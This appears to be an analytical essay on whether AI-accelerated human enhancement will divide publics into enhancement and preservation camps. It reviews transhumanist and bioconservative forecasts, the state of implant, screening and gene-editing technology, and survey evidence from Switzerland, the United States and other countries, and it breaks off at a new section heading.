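# Will advanced AI divide publics into enhancement and preservation camps, and how hard would the division become?

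## The predicted split and how to recognise it

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's abilities above the ordinary human range, rather than to restore a function lost to illness or injury. Drugs, surgery, implants and genetic changes can serve either purpose. Since the 1970s, writers have occasionally predicted that the choice between using and refusing such tools will reorganise politics, with voters dividing less over taxes or religion and more over whether human beings should stay roughly as they are. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to this prediction because it speeds up the biology and engineering that enhancement depends on. It may also give people whom machines outperform a new reason to want more memory or quicker thought.

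The same brain implant can be a treatment or an enhancement, depending on who receives it. A surgeon might use it to treat a woman with early dementia, so that she can recall what she could at fifty, or to enhance a healthy law student who wants to memorise a whole casebook. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) explains, developers of even the strangest device can therefore nearly always point to some patient who needs it, and so bring it to market as medicine.

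The line between treatment and enhancement is real, but people can draw it in different places. Philosophers often count any biomedical change beyond what health requires as enhancement, such as raising an average memory to a gifted level, even though plenty of people are born with gifted memories. The definition above is stricter. Vaccines fit neither definition well, because they raise resistance to disease above what nature provides, yet almost everyone calls them medicine. A champion memoriser whose memory is reduced to average by a stroke is also a hard case, because she has no claim to treatment if treatment means returning people to the normal range. Campaigners on either side will therefore have some freedom to choose which word to use, and "treatment" is easier to defend.

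Transhumanists believe that people may and should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), they usually also want enhancements to be widely available, adults to decide which to use, and parents normally to decide for their children. Bostrom, who was defending transhumanism, contrasted this view with that of bioconservatives such as the bioethicist Leon Kass and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who oppose using technology to modify human nature and often want broad bans. "Bioconservative" was a transhumanist term, and *The Next Digital Divide* (Ford 2005) lists it with "left luddites" and "technophobes" among the names that transhumanists gave their opponents.

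For forecasting, it is more useful to define bioconservatism narrowly, as the view that people should refuse some changes to human nature even when those changes are safe and fairly shared. A bioconservative in this sense would object to the law student's implant even if it were harmless and free on public insurance, while many other critics of enhancement would not. The sociologist James Hughes (2009), in *Technoprogressive Biopolitics of Human Enhancement*, wrote that religious authority and fear of spiritual pollution generally motivate bioconservatives of the right, while those of the left act, at least by their own account, out of concern for equality, liberty and the public good. Someone who objects only to inequality could come to accept a cheap implant. A coalition between such people and those who object on principle may therefore look solid while the technology is expensive and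 risky, but split later.

The two predicted groups are an enhancement camp, which favours technological change to human beings, and a preservation camp, which resists it. People can oppose AI without belonging to the preservation camp. For example, an illustrator who wants image generators banned may be eager to get a memory implant. Even professional ethicists' views don't all fit into two camps. In *The Ethics of Human Enhancement*, Giubilini and Sanyal (2015) identified three main positions, which they called permissive, restrictive and conservative.

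### The predictions

The Iranian-born novelist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, described the oldest version of the split in *Up-Wingers: A Futurist Manifesto* (1973). He complained that left and right both accept the basic human predicament and only try to make life more bearable within it. Up-wingers, he wrote, "accept no human predicament as permanent" (quoted on the blog dw2 in *Transcending left and right?*, 2018). He classed everyone else as Down, including the revolutionary left. He was declaring the old camps obsolete more than predicting two evenly matched new ones.

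Even Esfandiary's admirers remained divided over the roles of markets and the state. William Danks, a libertarian who had loved Esfandiary's previous book, reviewed the manifesto for Reason in *Optimism One; Up-Wingers*. He found proposals for collective child-rearing, government educational broadcasting and a United Nations council to plan technology, and concluded that "socialism plus the computer still equals socialism". Some forty-five years later, dw2 described the quarrel as unresolved, with some up-wingers trusting markets and fearing the state while others wanted a welfare system and distrusted corporations. Up-wingers agree that people should transcend their limits, but this has so far settled very little about who pays for it or who regulates it.

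Hughes made the prediction more carefully, and his version is the easiest to test. *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) starts from two existing axes of politics, economic and cultural, and argues that a person's place on one tells little about their place on the other. Hughes thought biotechnology was adding a third axis, which he called biopolitics, with transhumanists at one end and "bio-Luddites" at the other. He expected it to cut across the older two rather than replace them, and to produce unfamiliar alliances. He thought intellectuals had already defined the opposing sides but mass parties had yet to form, which was roughly the state of left-right economic politics in 1864, when Marx helped to found the International Workingmen's Association. His book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) developed the claim. A reviewer, in Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway*, then inflated it, predicting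 that the conflict between transhumanists and bioconservatives would become "the chief ideological divide" of the century.

Hughes cited a 2002 petition as evidence that biopolitics was independent of the old political divisions. The activist Jeremy Rifkin circulated the petition, which implicitly endorsed a Republican-backed bill to criminalise medical research using embryos, and more than a hundred bioethicists and progressive activists signed it. This briefly put environmentalists and anti-abortion campaigners on the same side. But when supporters of the research contacted the signers, many turned out not to know that they had endorsed making it a crime, and separate petitions for progressives and conservatives soon multiplied. The episode could as easily be evidence that the old divisions return quickly once people learn who else has signed.

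He later moved closer to the second reading. In *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All*, Hughes (2020) conceded that the three-axis model still described intellectuals but that, among voters, the culture wars had absorbed disputes over technology. Education and income shaped who expected to gain from science, and climate, stem cells and then masks had each divided people along existing partisan lines. On this account, the original mistake was to expect the public to divide as bioethicists had under George W. Bush. The retraction is also open to some doubt. Most of its examples are about trust in science, and few are about enhancement. It also placed optimists about technology on the cultural left, which fit less well by 2025, when several of the most prominent technology billionaires had aligned themselves with Donald Trump.

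Which of Hughes's two positions is right affects how hard the division is likely to become. If attitudes to enhancement cut across parties, people will keep finding allies in opposing parties, which tends to soften a conflict. If the parties absorb the issue, their existing hostility will carry over to it. A deep division is possible either way, but it would develop more easily in the second case.

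The most violent forecast comes from the computer scientist Hugo de Garis. His essay *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), written in 1989, said that ultra-intelligent machines would raise the primary global political issue of the next century. *The Artilect War* develops the forecast, in which humanity splits over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. Cosmists want to build them, as a kind of religion, while Terrans want to prevent this because they fear the machines will treat humans as pests. As household robots grow cleverer each year, the public becomes alarmed and political parties form around the question. Assassins and saboteurs then attack the firms involved. The Terrans strike first, before the machines are too strong, and the Cosmists, who have been expecting it, strike back in a war that kills billions late in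 the twenty-first century.

The evidence for this is slight. De Garis estimated the death toll by extending a curve from the Napoleonic wars (one million dead) through the two world wars. That shows how lethal a large war might be, but not whether one will happen. He based the split itself on votes at his own lectures, where audiences usually divided between 60/40 and 40/60, and he took the even result as a reason to expect bitterness. Yet he also reported that most people, himself included, felt highly ambivalent, so the votes are weak evidence that the public would form two sides willing to fight each other.

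His scheme also centres on a different question, whether to build the machines. The enhancers are a third group, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some Cyborgs hope this will end the conflict, since nobody would need to fear the machines if everybody became one. De Garis expected Terrans to reject the offer and to group Cyborgs with Cosmists. This is the most relevant part of his forecast here, because it describes how a fight about AI could become a fight about enhancement if opponents of AI came to see the two as the same thing. Three lawyers and bioethicists, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, feared a similar conflict even without the machines. In a passage that Bostrom quoted to dispute it, they warned that "posthumans" would probably see ordinary humans as inferiors fit to enslave or slaughter, that ordinary humans might see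 the posthumans as a threat and kill them first, and that the result was a "predictable potential for genocide".

More recent writers have gone back to FM-2030's vocabulary. The sociologist Steve Fuller, who wrote *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014) with Veronika Lipinska, foresaw a "90-degree revolution". In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, he divided the left into technocrats and communitarians, and the right into libertarians and traditionalists. He predicted that technocrats would join libertarians to form the Up pole, and communitarians would join traditionalists to form the Down pole. He admitted that getting elites to sign a manifesto would not be the same as winning elections with it. David Wood, in *Four political futures*, an essay from the mid-2010s, gave the shift ten to twenty years, which puts his deadline at about 2035. But his own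 scheme has four positions, and the two he takes most seriously, technolibertarian and technoprogressive, still divide along left-right lines over the role of the state.

Dan Zimmer's *A New Political Compass*, written in the first year of the second Trump administration, gave the most elaborate version of this prediction. Up-wingers think of life as information processing, to be expanded into space and on to silicon, while down-wingers think of it as a complex planetary system, to be kept in balance. Zimmer placed organisations on a seven-step scale from effective accelerationism, a movement for the fastest possible technological progress, to the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. He feared that both extremes were laying the groundwork to justify mass death. He acknowledged that the axis leaves out much of politics, because it applies only to people who have shifted their loyalty from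 humanity to life as a whole.

Oddly, that restriction means Zimmer's Down differs from the preservation camp. Its members care about the biosphere and may regard human nature as nothing special. Someone who thinks a memory implant degrades human dignity is, in his terms, an old-fashioned humanist who belongs to neither wing. Zimmer quotes Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, who in effect takes this humanist position when he complains that the technology billionaires do not care about the human being. Alexander Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, writes openly from the Down side and thinks the axis useful, but he concedes that the people he assigns to Down do not usually accept the name. Without a name they use for themselves, they are still some way from being a camp. In his earlier book *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), Thomas called it "spurious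 and simplistic" to think that this division would be the only question at stake.

So the forecasts describe different divisions. Fuller and Zimmer would class a supporter of economic degrowth as Down even if she wants the memory implant for her father and would like one herself. Hughes would place her closer to the transhumanists, and she could belong to any of de Garis's camps. Signs that one of these divisions is opening are weak evidence for the others.

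### The case against any split

The opposing prediction is that enhancements will arrive gradually, each becoming ordinary before the next appears, so a population will never have to choose sides. Bostrom gave the best-known argument for it. He expected a continuum of differently modified people that overlaps with the continuum of unmodified people, because people already differ enormously in strength, health and talent, and modern societies hold together anyway. The tallest ninety percent of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest tenth but do not, and he saw no reason why the enhanced should be different. He granted that discrimination and stigma, for or against modified people, could become serious.

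The nature of the technology supports his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biomedical enhancements improve particular capacities and carry trade-offs; a longer life, for example, might bring a longer period of frailty. A man with a memory implant but unenhanced eyesight and hips does not obviously belong to a new kind of being. And if developers introduce each device as a medical treatment, the first users will be patients, whom few people want to oppose.

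This seems right as an argument against war between two species, but it is weaker as an argument against political camps. People who disagree about abortion have organised against each other for decades without being two biological populations. Height is also a poor comparison because nobody chooses it, whereas people do choose to get an implant or edit an embryo, and others can read that choice as a statement of values. Bostrom himself seems to have expected some politics. In *Human Enhancement Ethics*, he and Savulescu saw a possible chance for bioethicists to shape the debate before it settled into a "fixedly linear ideological tug-of-war". The piecemeal prediction is therefore best taken as a claim about how the technology will arrive, which leaves open how people will respond to any single conspicuous piece.

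### What exists in 2026

The relevant technologies are still mostly therapeutic. Brain implants are in trials with severely disabled patients. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a person in January 2024, a man with paralysis who learned to move a computer cursor with it. By September 2025 the company reported twelve recipients. An implant's electrodes produce a noisy record of firing neurons, and an AI model called a decoder is trained to turn that record into an intended movement or word. Better decoders have done much to make speech-restoring implants practical.

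A memory implant has also had early human tests. In 2018 researchers at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that memory depends on. They modelled the firing pattern that accompanied successful recall in each patient, then stimulated the hippocampus with that pattern. Performance on short-term memory tasks rose by roughly a third. The researchers compared each patient with their own baseline, so the result does not show whether the device was repairing memory or enhancing it.

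Embryo screening is further along commercially. Fertility clinics have tested embryos for single-gene diseases since about 1990. Newer companies combine thousands of small genetic effects into a score, and by 2025 two American firms, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were offering scores that covered intelligence. The gains are modest. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the top-scoring embryo would average about 2.5 IQ points more than a typical one from the same parents. The scores come from statistical learning on large genetic databases and should improve as the databases grow. Choosing among embryos that a couple has already produced does not take anyone beyond the human range, but the public probably won't care about that distinction.

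Gene editing is an approved treatment for sickle cell disease, and in 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated an infant with an editing therapy made for his own mutation. These treatments are not designed to make changes that pass to children. Edits to embryos can be inherited. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos in 2018, he was widely condemned, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. AI helps with gene editing by predicting protein structures and designing editing tools. In 2024 the company Profluent released an editor designed by a language model trained on protein sequences, and showed that it worked in human cells. Knowing which of thousands of genes to change for a complex trait such as memory is much harder than designing a safe editor.

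AI also gives people a motive for enhancement. Thomas describes transhumanists who expect machine intelligence to far surpass human intelligence and who see merging the mind with computers as humanity's only hope of surviving it. If many people came to believe that, demand for the law student's implant could grow well before it worked well.

### Four levels of division

"Divided" can mean several things, and a forecast that does not specify which is hard to get wrong. Four levels need separate measures.

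| Level | What it consists of | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | People give different answers about the same use of a technology | The spread of survey answers, and whether they pile up at both ends or in the middle |
| Sorting | Positions line up with party, religion or another group identity | The correlation between position and identity, followed over time |
| Hostility | Each side dislikes and avoids the other's members | Ratings of warmth towards the other side; willingness to befriend, hire or marry them |
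| Organised conflict | Groups act against each other | Contested bans, separate schools or clinics, violence |

An even split on the first measure is, by itself, weak evidence of two camps. Half of a sample may favour the memory implant and half oppose it while hardly any of them care, which is roughly what de Garis's ambivalent audiences suggest. Surveys need to measure strength of feeling as well as direction. They also need to specify what a brain implant is for, because people will answer differently about treating a dementia patient than about helping a student.

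Sorting can increase without any change in overall opinion. Suppose half of Democrats and half of Republicans favour the implant this year, and ten years later seventy percent of one party and thirty percent of the other do. If the parties are the same size, national support has not changed, but the issue now divides the parties.

The third level, affective polarization, is dislike and distrust of the other group's members, as distinct from disagreement with their views. It is the easiest level to misread because American partisans already dislike one another a good deal. If enhancement becomes a party issue, surveys will show hostility between its supporters and opponents even if the implant has added none of it. The right test is to compare supporters and opponents within the same party, or to describe a stranger whose party is given and measure whether mentioning the implant changes how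 respondents feel about that person.

Bans are an unreliable measure of the fourth level, because a country can ban something that nearly everyone there opposes. Reason's reviewer complained in the 2000s that Germany, Austria and Norway had prohibited the creation of human embryonic stem cell lines, but those countries did not divide into opposing camps over it. A ban counts as conflict when one organised group fights it and another defends it. Separate institutions, such as schools that refuse enhanced pupils or insurers that serve only the unenhanced, are stronger evidence because they are expensive to run and reduce contact between the sides. Violence also counts, but an attack by one person does not show that there is a movement behind it.

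A division can reach a higher level without reaching the lower ones, so each level needs its own probability. Sorting can occur on an issue that nobody feels strongly about, and a small, intense movement can win a ban while most of the public has no opinion.

The probabilities apply to democracies, where parties compete, polls are regular and people can organise openly. The United States has by far the best documentation, but it is unusually partisan, so its results may overstate what would happen elsewhere. The dates are 2035 and 2050. The first is close enough that most of the technology involved is already in trials or on sale, and it is also about when Wood's ten to twenty years end. By 2050, children whose parents chose them using the scores sold in 2025 will be in their mid-twenties, old enough to vote and to have their own opinions about that choice. De Garis's war would come after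 both dates, so only its early stages, the parties and the sabotage, can be checked.

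## Surveys of attitudes to human enhancement

Pollsters have asked the public about enhancement for at least a decade. Their results mostly cover the first two levels of division, which are how far people disagree and whether the disagreement follows religion, sex or party. They have seldom asked supporters and opponents what they think of each other. Most polls also measure opinion only once, so a Swiss survey repeated after two years is unusually useful.

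### The shrinking middle in Switzerland

*Evolving User Profiles and Adoption of Cyborg Technologies* (Frascaria, Festic and Latzer, 2026) reports surveys of 1,000 Swiss internet users in 2023 and a new sample of 1,078 in 2025. It defines cyborg technologies as wearable devices, implants under the skin and brain-computer interfaces used without a medical need. The surveys asked how far respondents agreed with two statements based on Bostrom's account of transhumanist values, what benefits and risks they expected, and how close they were to using such a product. This last measure, called adoption readiness, runs from 1 (never having heard of the products) to 7 (already using one).

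The researchers then ran a latent profile analysis, which finds groups of people who give similar combinations of answers. They settled on three groups and named them Skeptical, Considering and Convinced. The table gives each group's size and average scores in 2023 and 2025.

| Profile | Share of sample | Transhumanist agreement (1–5) | Expected benefits (1–5) | Adoption readiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
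| Skeptical | 40.8% → 42.6% | 1.77 → 1.66 | 1.69 → 1.62 | 1.23 → 1.30 |
| Considering | 48.1% → 43.7% | 3.02 → 2.86 | 2.79 → 2.98 | 1.23 → 1.31 |
| Convinced | 11.1% → 13.7% | 3.39 → 3.04 | 3.36 → 3.04 | 5.64 → 6.11 |

The undecided group shrank by 4.4 points and the groups at both ends grew. Frascaria and colleagues therefore described a "mild polarization trend", while noting that the undecided group was still the largest. In their discussion they wrote that polarization "is intensifying", but the data are too limited to support this stronger claim.

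A chi-square test comparing the group sizes in the two years gave a p-value of .06. This means that if Swiss opinion had not changed, chance differences between the samples would still produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% cutoff. The Skeptical group's gain of 1.8 points is smaller than the margin of error on either survey. The two samples also contain different people, so nobody can tell whether those who were undecided in 2023 had become opponents by 2025. Two surveys are also too few to distinguish a trend from a temporary fluctuation.

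The groups are also less like camps than their names suggest. In 2025 the Convinced averaged 3.04 on the transhumanist statements, almost exactly the midpoint between agreeing and disagreeing, and they expected barely more benefit than the Considering group did. They stood out for their adoption readiness, so they are mainly people who say they already use one of these products or intend to. Their growth of 2.6 points therefore probably reflects the rise in reported use, from 5.1 to 8.9 percent of the sample.

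That rise is doubtful. Few users listed their devices when the researchers invited them to, and some of those who did named pacemakers and cochlear implants, despite instructions to leave out medical equipment. Someone with a pacemaker and no interest in enhancement could therefore have been counted among the Convinced. The researchers treat 8.9 percent as an upper bound. They also point out that people made the same mistake in both years, so it should not have caused the increase, but this is hard to confirm with so few devices listed.

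The spread of answers across the whole sample, measured by the standard deviation, is a simpler check on polarization. It fell slightly for agreement with transhumanism (0.97 to 0.92), rose slightly for expected benefits (0.85 to 0.89) and hardly changed for expected risks. There are some signs of groups moving apart, though the changes are small on a five-point scale. The Considering group came to expect more benefit while the Skeptical group came to expect less, and the gap in perceived risk between the Skeptical and Convinced groups widened from about 0.3 to 0.5 points.

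The clearest change over the two years was a fall in transhumanist values, from an average of 2.55 to 2.35. Over the same period, reported use rose and the share who had never heard of such products fell from 75 to 67 percent. Frascaria and colleagues explain this with a familiar pattern in which the first users of a technology are often enthusiasts with a cause and later ones just want something useful. If they are right, enhancement could become common without producing an enhancement camp, because most users would not see the implant as part of a wider cause.

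The measure is rough, though. Agreement fell most for the statement that these technologies "can solve almost all societal problems", which a person can doubt while still wanting a better memory. Average agreement also fell for seven of the eight possible benefits but rose sharply, from 1.51 to 2.16, for the most transhumanist of them, reaching a higher, "posthuman" form of life. People seem unlikely to have turned away from transhumanist values and towards that hope in the same two years, so one of the questions may not be measuring what the researchers intended.

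### American opinion in 2016 and 2021

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked more detailed questions about enhancement, though its main surveys are now old. Pew asked 4,726 adults for *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities* (2016) about three changes to healthy people: a brain chip to improve concentration and information processing, gene editing to give a baby a much lower risk of serious disease, and synthetic blood to increase speed and strength. About seven in ten were worried about the chips, and nearly as many about the gene editing. UPI (2016) reported that 34 percent were enthusiastic about the chips and 49 percent about the gene editing. The figures for each technology add up to more than 100 percent because some people were both worried and enthusiastic, much like de Garis's audiences.

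Pew returned to the subject in November 2021 with a survey of 10,260 adults, about half of whom answered the enhancement questions. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports that 56 percent thought widespread use of brain chips for faster and more accurate thinking would be a bad idea for society, 13 percent thought it would be a good idea, and 31 percent were unsure. Seventy-eight percent would not want such a chip themselves.

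Opinion on embryos was more even. Pew Research Center's *Americans are closely divided over editing a baby's genes* (2022) found that 30 percent thought editing embryos to greatly reduce the risk of serious disease would be a good idea for society, 30 percent thought it would be a bad idea, and 39 percent were not sure. But when asked about their own baby, 97 percent took a side; 48 percent wanted the edit and 49 percent did not. Both results could accurately be called "closely divided", but only the second resembles a country with two camps. A question that leaves respondents little room to express doubt can make an uncertain public look split in this way.

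In the five years between the surveys, He Jiankui's gene-edited twins were born and the world went through most of two years of pandemic, yet the share of Americans who wanted the edit for their own baby was 48 percent both times. The share who would refuse a brain chip rose from 66 to 78 percent, but Pew had changed its description of the chip, which could account for some of the rise. Both surveys also predate Neuralink's first human implant in 2024, so respondents were judging the idea of a brain chip before many had seen a paralysed man use one to play chess.

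### Religion, sex and party

Religion divides Americans on enhancement more than any other trait Pew reported. Pew classed people as high in religious commitment if they attended services weekly, prayed daily and called religion very important to them. Pew Research Center's *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements* (2022) reports that 81 percent of this group said brain chips would be "meddling with nature" and cross a line. People low in commitment were split, 50 to 49. Embryo editing crossed a line for 72 percent of the high-commitment group, while 64 percent of the low-commitment group called it no different from other efforts at self-improvement. Among white evangelical Protestants, 79 percent objected to the chips. Atheists were the only religious group clearly favourable to all the enhancements Pew described.

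These gaps could give a preservation camp a base, since congregations already meet every week and have leaders. But the base would be narrow, because only 18 percent of respondents had high religious commitment, and 46 percent of those thought embryo editing was a bad idea for society. These highly committed opponents were about 8 percent of all respondents, out of the 30 percent who were opposed. Most opponents are moderately religious or hardly religious at all, and organisers would have to reach them some other way.

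A more recent study found that religious groups differ only slightly in their support for gene editing. Solomon, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Which religious and personal characteristics predict attitudes toward gene editing*, surveyed 4,939 American adults and compared nine religious and non-religious groups, adjusting for factors such as age and politics. On a seven-point scale, average support for gene editing in general ranged only from 4.56 among mainline Protestants to 5.04 among atheists. Concern varied more, from 3.95 among atheists to 4.97 among Muslims. Muslims also had the second-highest average support, so concern and support can evidently go together. The question about support did not distinguish between uses such as curing sickle cell disease and raising intelligence, which may explain why every group was mildly in favour on average.

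Men are keener than women on nearly all of these enhancements. In 2021, Pew Research Center found that 20 percent of men and 6 percent of women thought brain chips a good idea for society. Frascaria and colleagues found a similar gap in Switzerland, though it may be narrowing. Men's odds of being Convinced rather than Skeptical were 3.8 times women's in 2023 and 2.2 times in 2025. Education and income made little consistent difference to Swiss attitudes. A gap between the sexes would not easily split the public into two camps, because men and women live together and usually have to make decisions about embryos together.

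Party is the most important trait for the forecast, and Americans did divide sharply by party over regulation. Pew Research Center asked whether people worried more that government would go too far in regulating brain chips or not far enough. 64 percent of Democrats feared too little regulation, while 62 percent of Republicans feared too much. The figures for embryo editing were nearly identical, and the gap was if anything wider for robotic exoskeletons, which people found much less troubling. This pattern suggests that respondents were mostly giving their usual opinion of government, which is also how Pew interpreted the answers.

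The parties differ much less over the technologies themselves. When Pew described who liked or disliked brain chips and embryo editing, it mentioned sex, religion and familiarity, but mentioned party only when discussing regulation. This is weak evidence, because Pew may have left out a modest gap between the parties. Pew Research Center has also found that politics influences views of biomedical issues less than views of climate and energy. In *A CRISPR New World*, a 2017 survey of 2,493 Americans, people on the right were less supportive of research on human genetic modification than people on the left, but still supportive. Solomon and colleagues found that political orientation had a correlation of only 0.15 with support for gene editing and 0.20 with concern, ignoring the sign. Squaring these correlations shows that politics could account for about 2 percent of the variation in support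 and 4 percent of the variation in concern.

Distrust of the health care system was a better predictor of concern, with a correlation of 0.35. If distrust of medicine becomes a partisan trait, as it partly did during the pandemic, attitudes to gene editing could split along party lines even if no one campaigns on the issue.

The way attitudes now divide between the parties would hinder a preservation camp in the United States. White evangelicals are among the strongest opponents of brain chips and mostly vote Republican, but most Republicans worry that regulation will go too far. Democrats are more willing to regulate but less likely to think that a moral line has been crossed. A campaign for a ban would need to combine Republicans' moral objections with Democrats' confidence in government. For now, this fits Hughes's original expectation of unfamiliar alliances better than his retraction.

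### How the purpose changes the answer

Attitudes in these surveys vary most with the purpose of the technology. In its 2021 survey, Pew followed its main questions with a list of other possible uses for the same two technologies.

| Use | Favour | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain chip to restore movement in paralysed people | 77% | 8% | 14% |
| Brain chip to turn thoughts into text | 32% | 34% | 32% |
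| Brain chip to search the internet by thought | 25% | 42% | 31% |
| Gene editing to treat a serious disease a person already has | 71% | 10% | 18% |
| Gene editing to make a baby more attractive | 5% | 74% | 20% |

Sixty-four percent also favoured brain chips to treat mental decline in old age. So most Americans would support an implant for the woman with early dementia, but most thought it a bad idea for people like the law student. Highly religious people largely agree with everyone else about treatment, and 57 percent of them favour gene editing for a disease a person already has.

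Wording makes just as much difference in questions about embryos. In Pew's 2018 survey of 2,537 adults, 72 percent thought it appropriate to change an unborn baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, and 60 percent accepted doing so to reduce a risk later in life, according to Medical Xpress (2018). But 80 percent rejected changing genes to make the baby more intelligent, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Majority of Americans support human genome editing, poll finds*. A pollster could therefore find either public support for "editing babies" or public opposition to it, depending on which purpose the question named.

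Support also depends on how far a change goes. In 2016, 47 percent of Americans thought synthetic blood appropriate if it raised people's speed and strength to their own peak, but only 28 percent did if it raised them far above those of any human known to date. Many people seem to have something like the stricter definition of enhancement in mind, and object most when a technology takes someone beyond the ordinary human range.

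Survey respondents seem less interested in whether edits pass to future generations, a distinction that matters a great deal to scientists and regulators. *Views of the Swiss public towards gene editing* (2026) found that the answers of 3,587 people grouped into one attitude to therapy and another to enhancement, but within each, respondents treated editing an embryo much like editing a child or an adult. Women were somewhat less supportive of both therapy and enhancement. Pew's respondents were a little more attentive to inheritance when asked about it directly, and 48 percent said that editing would be more acceptable if its effects were not passed on.

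### Embryo screening, the newest battleground

Embryo screening has attracted more recent polling than brain implants, probably because companies already sell it. The headline results seem to conflict. In a 2023 survey of more than 1,400 adults, Harvard Medical School researchers found that 72 percent approved of screening embryos with polygenic scores, the kind that Nucleus Genomics and Herasight sell, and only 11 percent disapproved. In November 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank critical of the practice, published a YouGov poll in which four in five respondents had at least some concerns about the future of embryo screening. The center's summary, *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025), added that very few Americans wanted Silicon Valley to "hack" reproduction.

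Both results can be true, because nearly all the respondents in the Harvard survey expressed concerns about harm to individuals or society, and most of them still approved of screening. People can easily have some concern and also approve of screening in general. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* reported that the same researchers found only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease. People who approved of screening for heart disease but not for height would count as supporters in one headline and as worried in the other.

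More people would use screening for intelligence than those results suggest. Progress Educational Trust reported that in a survey published in Science, 43 percent of Americans were willing to screen their embryos for intelligence, and a third said they would be likely to edit an embryo's genes to improve the child's chances of university admission. The researchers asked people what they would do themselves, which is different from asking whether they approve of a practice or want it to be legal. A parent could easily dislike widespread screening but still not want their child to be the only one unscreened. In Pew's 2021 survey, 73 percent thought most parents would feel pressure to edit their babies' genes if the practice became widespread.

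In an August 2026 study in Nature Human Behaviour, Awad and colleagues surveyed 1,467 Americans about embryo screening (Dolan 2026, *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*). When asked in general terms, participants favoured screening for disease over screening for traits like intelligence, though 61 percent were open to screening for non-medical traits. But when they had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

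The framing may explain some of this. A "risk of low IQ" makes below-average intelligence sound like a condition to prevent, and people might respond differently to an offer to turn an average child into a gifted one. But clinics are free to use the same framing, so the result is a fair guide to how customers may behave. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute (2026), the participants came from Prolific, an online panel. They may be more comfortable with technology than most people. As with the Ethics and Public Policy Center's poll, the sponsor's interests matter, because Julian Savulescu, who co-wrote the study, has long argued that parents should select the embryo likely to have the best life.

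If people condemn selection for intelligence but use it themselves, the public would not divide cleanly into two camps, because some of the preservation camp's supporters would also be the clinics' customers. Polls can't show whether this would weaken the camp, as people stopped condemning what they had done, or leave a smaller core that was angrier for having lost allies.

### Outside the United States and Western Europe

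There is much less evidence from other regions, and it often comes from unrepresentative groups. In *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* (2026), 69 percent of 575 Muslim undergraduates disagreed with gene editing for enhancement, and 31 percent agreed with it at least somewhat. Many of the students strongly agreed that such editing would conflict with Islamic law. Embryo screening met less opposition.

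An economics student in the sample objected that God had created humans perfect and that unequal access to enhancement would create unfair advantages. Hughes attributed the first kind of objection to the bioconservative right and the second to the left, but this student held both. The two kinds of opponent may be harder to separate than they appear in bioethicists' writings, and a cheap, widely available implant would address only his objection about fairness. These were Muslim students, so we can infer little from their answers about Malaysia's other religious groups or about older people.

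The largest international sample, which is also the least representative, comes from McCaughey and colleagues, who recruited 12,562 social media users from 185 countries, mainly the United States, Britain and China. *Predicting Public Attitudes Toward Gene Editing of Germlines* reports that their median age was 24 and 62 percent were male. While 63 percent supported editing embryos to prevent a debilitating disease, only 18 percent agreed with gene editing for intelligence, even though young men are usually the group most open to enhancement. Pew's 2019–20 surveys found the same contrast in many of the places it polled, where majorities accepted gene editing to treat a baby's serious disease but rejected it for raising intelligence. The distinction between treatment and enhancement therefore does not seem to be unique to Americans. It is largely unknown whether religion or party divides people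 elsewhere as it does in the United States.

### What early polls can show about later conflict

Opinion about an unfamiliar technology can reverse quickly once the technology exists. The Science paper, as quoted by the bioethics news site BioEdge (2025), reports that most Americans objected to in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in a 1969 Harris poll. In 1978, a month after the birth of the first IVF baby, more than 60 percent supported it and would consider using it. In the paper's recent survey, 78 percent thought IVF morally acceptable or not a moral issue, and 6 percent thought it wrong.

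Only 5 percent of the people Pew surveyed in 2021 had heard a lot about brain chips for faster thinking, and 8 percent had heard a lot about editing embryos to prevent disease. Many probably formed their opinions as they read the questions, and those opinions could change if an edited embryo became a healthy child or if a death linked to either technology was widely reported.

Comparing people who had and had not heard of embryo editing gives a rough idea of how opinion might change as it becomes familiar. Among people who had heard nothing about it, 49 percent were unsure, 23 percent thought it was a good idea and 28 percent thought it was a bad one. Among those who knew something about it, only 26 percent were unsure, while 43 percent thought it was good and 31 percent bad. If others followed the same path, support would grow most, opposition would not shrink, and disagreement would widen.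 Among people who knew something about brain chips, 19 percent thought they were a good idea and 55 percent a bad one, so familiarity had done little to reduce opposition. The comparison is only suggestive, because people who like new technology are more likely to read about it.

Surveys are more useful for predicting which groups and issues a conflict over enhancement would involve than whether one will happen. The polls suggest that a politician or church organising opposition should start with highly religious people and focus on raising intelligence, whether through embryos or in healthy brains, while leaving treatments for paralysed patients alone. They are less informative about how many people a movement would need. The 6 percent of American adults who still think IVF is wrong number more than fifteen million. Though a small minority in national polls, they are more than enough to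 run a movement if they care enough and someone organises them.

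## Experiments on what people would refuse and what they would ban

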